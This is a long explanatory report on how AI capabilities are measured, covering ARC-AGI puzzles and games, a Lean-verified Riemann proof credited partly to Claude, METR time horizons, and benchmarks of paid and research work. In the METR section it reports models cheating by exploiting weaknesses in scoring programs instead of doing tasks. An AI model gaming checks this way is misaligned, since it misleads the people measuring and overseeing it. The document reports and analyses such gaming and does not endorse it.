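A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, according to the standard definition in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). Psychologists establish a test's validity by studying people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a test may lose its validity outside the population it was designed for. It compares giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm to read its pulse.

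Working memory illustrates the objection. One task that Hendrycks and colleagues use is to add 40 to the end of the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse the list. A person who is good at such tasks is probably also good at mental arithmetic and following complicated arguments, because those use working memory too. A two-line computer program could do the same task with a million numbers but would be useless for anything else.

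*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) takes the objection much further, but its evidence is poor. Eight models got 100% on its 50-question knowledge test, which it calls "measurement theatre". This only shows that those models had saturated the test. The paper also calculates the chance of this result as about 1 in 10¹²⁰, but that assumes the models were guessing at random. Models that knew the answers would all get 100%.

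Burnell and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by limiting their framework to what a system can do, leaving open how the system does it. They also expect that some parts of human cognition will not matter for AI, and point out that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with lidar, a laser-based sensor. They describe their list of faculties as a starting point.

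Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the breadth of their tests. They define each ability by describing the task, and usually treat a good score on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also recommend rewording questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. The two-line program would pass one small part of their assessment and fail nearly all the rest.

These replies are good enough for claims about the tasks themselves. If a model can describe the film you showed it last weekend, it has a useful kind of memory, however it works. But the replies don't show that a score predicts the same things for a model as for a person. In people, g strongly predicts job performance and education. For AI systems, Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. A model at the 60th percentile for reasoning could therefore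 be much worse at office work than a person at the same percentile.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring how well a model performs across a broad range of tasks instead of trying to measure a hidden trait called intelligence. It also proposes measuring how success changes with difficulty, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones. This approach avoids the question of whether a human test is valid for machines. But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts, and having to make these choices is also the main weakness of the AGI score.

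### Why 57% does not mean 57% of the work or time

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they say other weightings could be reasonable. The weights do not reflect how hard each ability is to build.

The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. If each group of abilities continued at its past rate, models would gain the other 20 points in about 19 months but would never gain those 23. Projecting from the total alone, a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

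Models may be close to gaining an ability even if they now score zero on it. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. Long-term memory could improve just as suddenly if developers found a method that worked. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

The October 2025 paper considered a score of 100% unlikely within a year. That year has passed, but newer scores are needed to show how many of the 43 missing points the 2026 models have gained.

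## Can current models solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

The strongest models of late 2026 can solve at least some kinds of unfamiliar problem. They have worked out how to play new games without instructions, and in November a mathematician working with the LLM Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. But the best evidence comes from puzzles, games and mathematics, where the rules are exact and software can check the answer. This is much weaker evidence about work whose quality people have to judge.

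### Why Chollet measures learning instead of skill

AI researchers usually compare systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects that developers can raise this skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the system would handle something new.

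Suppose Ana and Ben play a card game equally well, but Ana has played 20 hands and Ben has played 20,000. If someone changed the rules tomorrow, we would expect Ana to adapt faster. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is:

I = the average, over many tasks, of G / (P + E)

- G is the generalization difficulty, meaning how far the task goes beyond what the system's knowledge and practice prepared it for.
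- P is the relevant knowledge the system started with (its priors).
- E is the relevant information it gained from practice (its experience).

If G is 10 and P is 1 for both players, and E is 1 for Ana and 99 for Ben, Ana scores 5 and Ben scores 0.1. The full formula also weights the tasks and averages over different courses of practice. Chollet defines the quantities using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. No general method can find that length, so nobody can calculate I for a real model.

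*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, calls the definition of intelligence as efficient learning a good step but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. That doubt seems right, because a doctor who learned slowly but knows a great deal is still useful, and several definitions of AGI are based only on what a system can do.

### How ARC puzzles and games work

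Chollet's practical substitute for the formula is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to turn the largest of several grey shapes red. Every cell of the answer must be correct. The puzzles require basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, but no factual knowledge or language. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old solutions should not help.

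Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. The 2025 version, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the format but combines several rules or steps in each puzzle. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 in the earlier version, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, uses games instead. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out by experimenting how to move, what the guards do and what ends the level. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

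The score depends on how many actions a system takes on each level, compared with people playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is 40 actions, a system that finishes in 200 scores lower than one that finishes in 40. This penalises blind guessing. The designers also had programs press random keys for up to a million steps, and required that these programs never beat any level after the first. However, reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a system may consider thousands of plans before pressing a key.

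The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. eWeek reported at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 that the people who tried it averaged 60%. A model can therefore outscore most people well before it reaches 100%.

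### How quickly the scores rose

ARC-AGI-1 was difficult for machines for about five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Scaling up LLMs made little difference, and models that answer without a reasoning stage still did poorly in March 2026. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3.

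The same companies then took little more than a year to master ARC-AGI-2. When the benchmark launched in March 2025, OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1%, and o3 scored about 3% that May. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

The foundation doubts that these scores reflect only general reasoning. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with software, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, including some close to most of the private ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt gave it only numbers and did not mention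 ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data contained ARC material, but it does not show how much the score would fall without it.

*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse, by asking for closely related applications of the same rule. In the earlier example, a model that had learned to find the largest shape should also be able to find it if the shapes were blue.

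Training on old puzzles should help less with ARC-AGI-3, because its designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The best models scored under 1% at first. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of game ka59 while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character, then failed the second level, which required matching shapes precisely.

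| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
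| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The March figure includes a later rescoring. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives it as the best early result. The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a leaderboard that lists one score per model without naming the harness. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter run, so the November scores are probably not comparable with the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

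The leaderboard also shows that models can do well on ARC-AGI-2 but badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3's games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October. Differences in harness may explain part of this gap, but we would expect such a gap if some developers had trained their models on ARC-style puzzles and little of what the models learned carried over to games.

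### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had already complained in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

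The foundation had good reason to restrict harnesses, because a programmer can put a lot of knowledge about a game into one. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-built harness but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Replying to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter seems to meet that condition, since it relies on documented features any developer can call, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

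Astra's score of 62.7% is the right one to compare with earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison.

The Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. It also doesn't tell the model how to play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. That baseline is the median among testers who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. The foundation had expected people to go on using fewer actions than models, but now accepts that Astra has passed them on this measure.

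Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", but 62.7% with the Standard harness and the setting at maximum. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. All six adapter runs scored at least 96.7%, so picking the best reasoning setting can't explain much of the difference, and almost all of it comes from the choice of harness.

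### What a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only what happens during the game. Chollet's formula also divides by everything relevant that the system learned beforehand, and an LLM's training includes far more text than any person could read. The score also leaves out computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, while the foundation paid human testers roughly $13 per game. On earlier ARC tests, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that costs could differ more than a thousandfold between systems with similar scores.

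*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that ARC may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. The ARC Prize foundation partly agrees. OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the AGI era, but the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI", because ARC's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

According to TBPN Digest (2026), the foundation began work on ARC-AGI-4 before March 2026 and planned a fifth version. Since Astra's result, it has been considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

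### From difficult exams to unsolved mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and its answers are known but unpublished. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch AI has since declared the tier saturated. The errors make the two scores hard to compare, but they are far too few to explain such a large rise.

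A model might still solve an exam problem because the problem's author adapted it from something in the training data. This is much less likely for a problem that nobody had solved. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of which include proofs that software can check. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* describes them as hundreds of solutions to unsolved problems, along with progress on others, and warns that confirming them could take some time. OpenAI says that the results without machine-checkable proofs could contain errors. How many of the manuscripts contain real discoveries won't be known until mathematicians have checked them.

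### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to how prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Many other theorems depend on this being true. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

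On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof, but he did not release a proof that people can read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge considers it unreadable.

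Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a mistake in that statement could turn a famous problem into an easy one. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems, therefore checked four things before declaring "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists them:

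1. Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported this.
3. The code proves exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Two independent tools compared the two statements.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some by outside developers in other programming languages. For two of these programs there is also a mathematical guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, that they never pass an invalid argument.

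Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of the checks. It shows that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The log also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, but only for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The joint statement lists Lean's official checker among the programs that had checked the complete exported proof, but the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) says that this recheck was still running on 22 November. The other checkers had finished without finding an error.

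The verification of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was a joint effort, which two organisations, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* makes it sound like two separate investigations. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the result is right. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not evidence against the proof.

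The checks do not show how much of the work Claude did, and Anthropic declined to comment. Hindustan Times summarises Alpöge's account, in which he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations and Claude determined how long the series had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end. He also says he is not yet an expert in Claude's part of the argument and that his description of it may make no sense. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation to help other mathematicians understand the methods.

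### Do these results show general problem-solving?

Some critics claim that LLMs only recombine memorised answers. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against this if "answers" means finished solutions, because no proof existed to memorise. Omni's *Två grupper bekräftar historiskt AI-mattebevis* cites Scientific American's similar view that the result is a sign AI can contribute to new discoveries as well as process existing knowledge. Astra's performance in private, unfamiliar games is also evidence against the claim, and it did not depend on a mathematician choosing the approach.

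The weaker criticism that models recombine known ideas does not separate LLMs from human researchers. It applies to the Riemann proof, which adapts Stepanov's method, but it also applies to a great deal of mathematics by people.

A more serious objection is that models succeed where software can check their answers and they can easily try again. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on what is correct. Mathematics in Lean meets both conditions. If Claude proposes a false step, Lean rejects it and Claude can try another, which takes only more computation. By contrast, a doctor can't try a thousand treatments on one patient. The paper concludes that models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not.

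Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, with ten plausible choices at each. A computer that tested a billion of the 10³⁰ possible routes per second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. A checker only rejects bad routes, so Claude must have been good at choosing what to try. ARC-AGI-3 is also a problem for this explanation, because every experiment in a game counts against the score and Astra still needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Once it had worked out a game's rules, however, it could search for a plan in its reasoning without using any actions.

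The results therefore refute the strong claim about memorisation, at least for the best models, but do not show how well the same abilities carry over to work without a reliable checker. This is partly because benchmarks need answers that can be marked, so researchers have mostly looked for success where checking is easy. The lack of similar results elsewhere is only weak evidence that models would fail there. Testing this would require unfamiliar tasks that experts have to judge, such as planning a kind of business that did not exist when the model's training ended.

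## How long and how realistic are the tasks that current models complete?

In spring 2026, METR estimated that the strongest model it had tested could complete about half of the well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Models do worse on everyday work, which rarely comes with complete instructions or an automatic check.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right, according to METR's *Task-Completion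 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The method has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that software can mark. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.
3. METR runs the model six times on each task inside a harness and records each run as a success or a failure.
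4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has this formula, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set it out:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

- p is the predicted probability of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success.
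- t is the human time in minutes.
- a is higher for a more capable model.
- b is the slope. It determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

At 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

On METR's older suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The log odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln 4 = 1.39 at 80%. The two horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so the slope b is 1.39 / 3.42 = 0.41. This slope is shallow, since halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. The table extends the same curve to higher success rates.

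| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 7 minutes | Curve extended |
| 95% | 2 minutes | Curve extended |
| 99% | 7 seconds | Curve extended |

The last row is better evidence of the curve's limits than of the model's ability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The same calculation gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, four times that of the newer and generally stronger Opus 4.5. Some of the difference between the two models' slopes is probably noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version of the formula with one slope for all models predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and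 a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He is right that the headline figure is a poor guide to what someone can delegate without checking. But a model that succeeds half the time overall may still be reliable on some tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks the model can handle may therefore get much better results than the average suggests.

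### What the horizons are and why they stop at 16 hours

The first five values in the table come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1 by METR (2026). The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
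| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for the suite to measure |

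METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which uses METR's data file as of October, puts Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4.9 hours. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

The intervals widen because the suite has too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that point, but the strongest models solve many of its hardest ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. A different result on one or two long tasks can therefore move the horizon by many hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the Opus 4.6 result "extremely noisy" on Twitter.

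Marcus correctly points out that the suite can still measure improvement at higher success rates. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview's horizon is about 4 hours at an 80% success rate.

Cheating makes the results harder to interpret. A model may look for a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR uses software to find suspicious runs and has people review them. In June 2026, METR got three conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. For example, suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if those three tasks are left out.

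Equal multiples on METR's scale may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was across this easy stretch. The later rise to Opus 4.5 and beyond is better evidence of growing ability because it was outside that stretch.

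### How METR's tasks differ from a job

METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Suppose a program calculates sales tax incorrectly. A freelancer might need four hours to fix it, including three and a half to learn how the program works, while the programmer who wrote it would need only half an hour. METR's method would count this as a four-hour task, although a model that completed it would save the company only half an hour of its own programmer's time.

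The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists limitations that METR itself acknowledges: the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. This goes too far, since completing a day's programming without help is useful even if it covers only part of a job. But his criticisms do show that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any two days of office work.

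METR agrees that its figures don't apply to work in general. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, grew similarly but differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

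On 20 November 2026, METR released an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Programming ability continued to grow exponentially. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks can't show how models handle judgement in general, but designing AI tests is METR's own job, so its staff are well qualified to judge whether a design is useful.

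### Tests closer to paid work

Benchmarks of paid work give very different scores partly because they define success differently. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, architectural plans and small video games, which took the freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That score is too old to describe the models of late 2026, and many of the projects need video, sound or three-dimensional design, where LLMs were particularly weak.

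GDPval, which OpenAI released at about the same time, gave much higher scores. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include writing legal briefs and nursing care plans. Professionals in the same field compare the model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% when GDPval launched. The model gets complete instructions and any files it needs, so GDPval leaves out much of the work of finding out what a client wants. A high win rate can also hide serious mistakes. If an accountant prefers nine of a model's ten reports to the expert's but the tenth would cause a tax penalty, the model still scores 90%.

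OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI produced this result itself. It shows that the newer model is better at those projects, but not how often its work is good enough to use.

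OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, for example by editing a spreadsheet and saving it in the right folder. In the original version, a script then checks whether the computer is in the required state. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. Those times come from simulations. The result is relevant to office work because an agent can use many business programs only through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

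Other tests are stricter about mistakes or repeat each task:

- AA-AnalystAgent asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts. This is a more demanding standard than a 62.5% average, which a model could reach without getting any question right every time.
- Harvey LAB-AA gives models legal assignments with several documents. Work with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on its main measure. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.
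- Agents' Last Exam gives partial credit for assignments with several steps. OpenAI reports a lead of 5.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra over Fable 5.2, but Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113.

Epoch AI has made the most direct comparison by giving models its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is strong evidence that a model can lead the benchmarks and still be unable to replace those employees, though Epoch AI is only one research organisation, and work elsewhere may be harder or easier for AI.

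### How a faulty benchmark distorts the picture

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for a long time. It contains 500 real problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests from the project's original fix. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after programmers screened the problems for quality.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the problem never mentioned. These 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a programmer who failed all of them for this reason and solved everything else would score 84%.

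The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original fix will use the name the test requires and pass, while a model that writes a different correct solution may fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of programming ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

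METR's time horizon estimates have also changed because METR updated its test. For Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although the models had not changed. METR attributes most of the shifts in its estimates to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

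### How much AI research can AI do?

AI research is especially important to test because models that could do it might speed up their own improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compares AI agents with human researchers by cost. METR's measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500.

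Six models each had up to $10,000 per run to improve on one of the later speed records in a contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and stronger models have since come out.

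AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. These are self-reported, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, 35% of those that involved starting it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

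From January to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, according to earlier OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much research. An agent that spends all night on a failed idea adds to the total, and OpenAI's researchers also had much more computing power than before.

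These success rates are far lower than you would expect from METR's horizons. OpenAI's agents complete slightly under half of tasks that take two to four hours, while Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's suite. For 80% success, Naam calculates horizons of about 9 minutes from Google's internal data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's suite are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

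Some of this gap arises because experts work faster than newcomers. Naam cites estimates that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but even a tenfold correction would leave gaps of about fourfold and threefold. The messiness of real projects probably explains much of the rest. Researchers may also keep the easy jobs for themselves or give agents harder ones as the agents improve, in which case the companies' success rates would understate progress. Naam is right that METR's horizons do not describe AI research inside these companies, though his 80% figures depend on his own adjustments.

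### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

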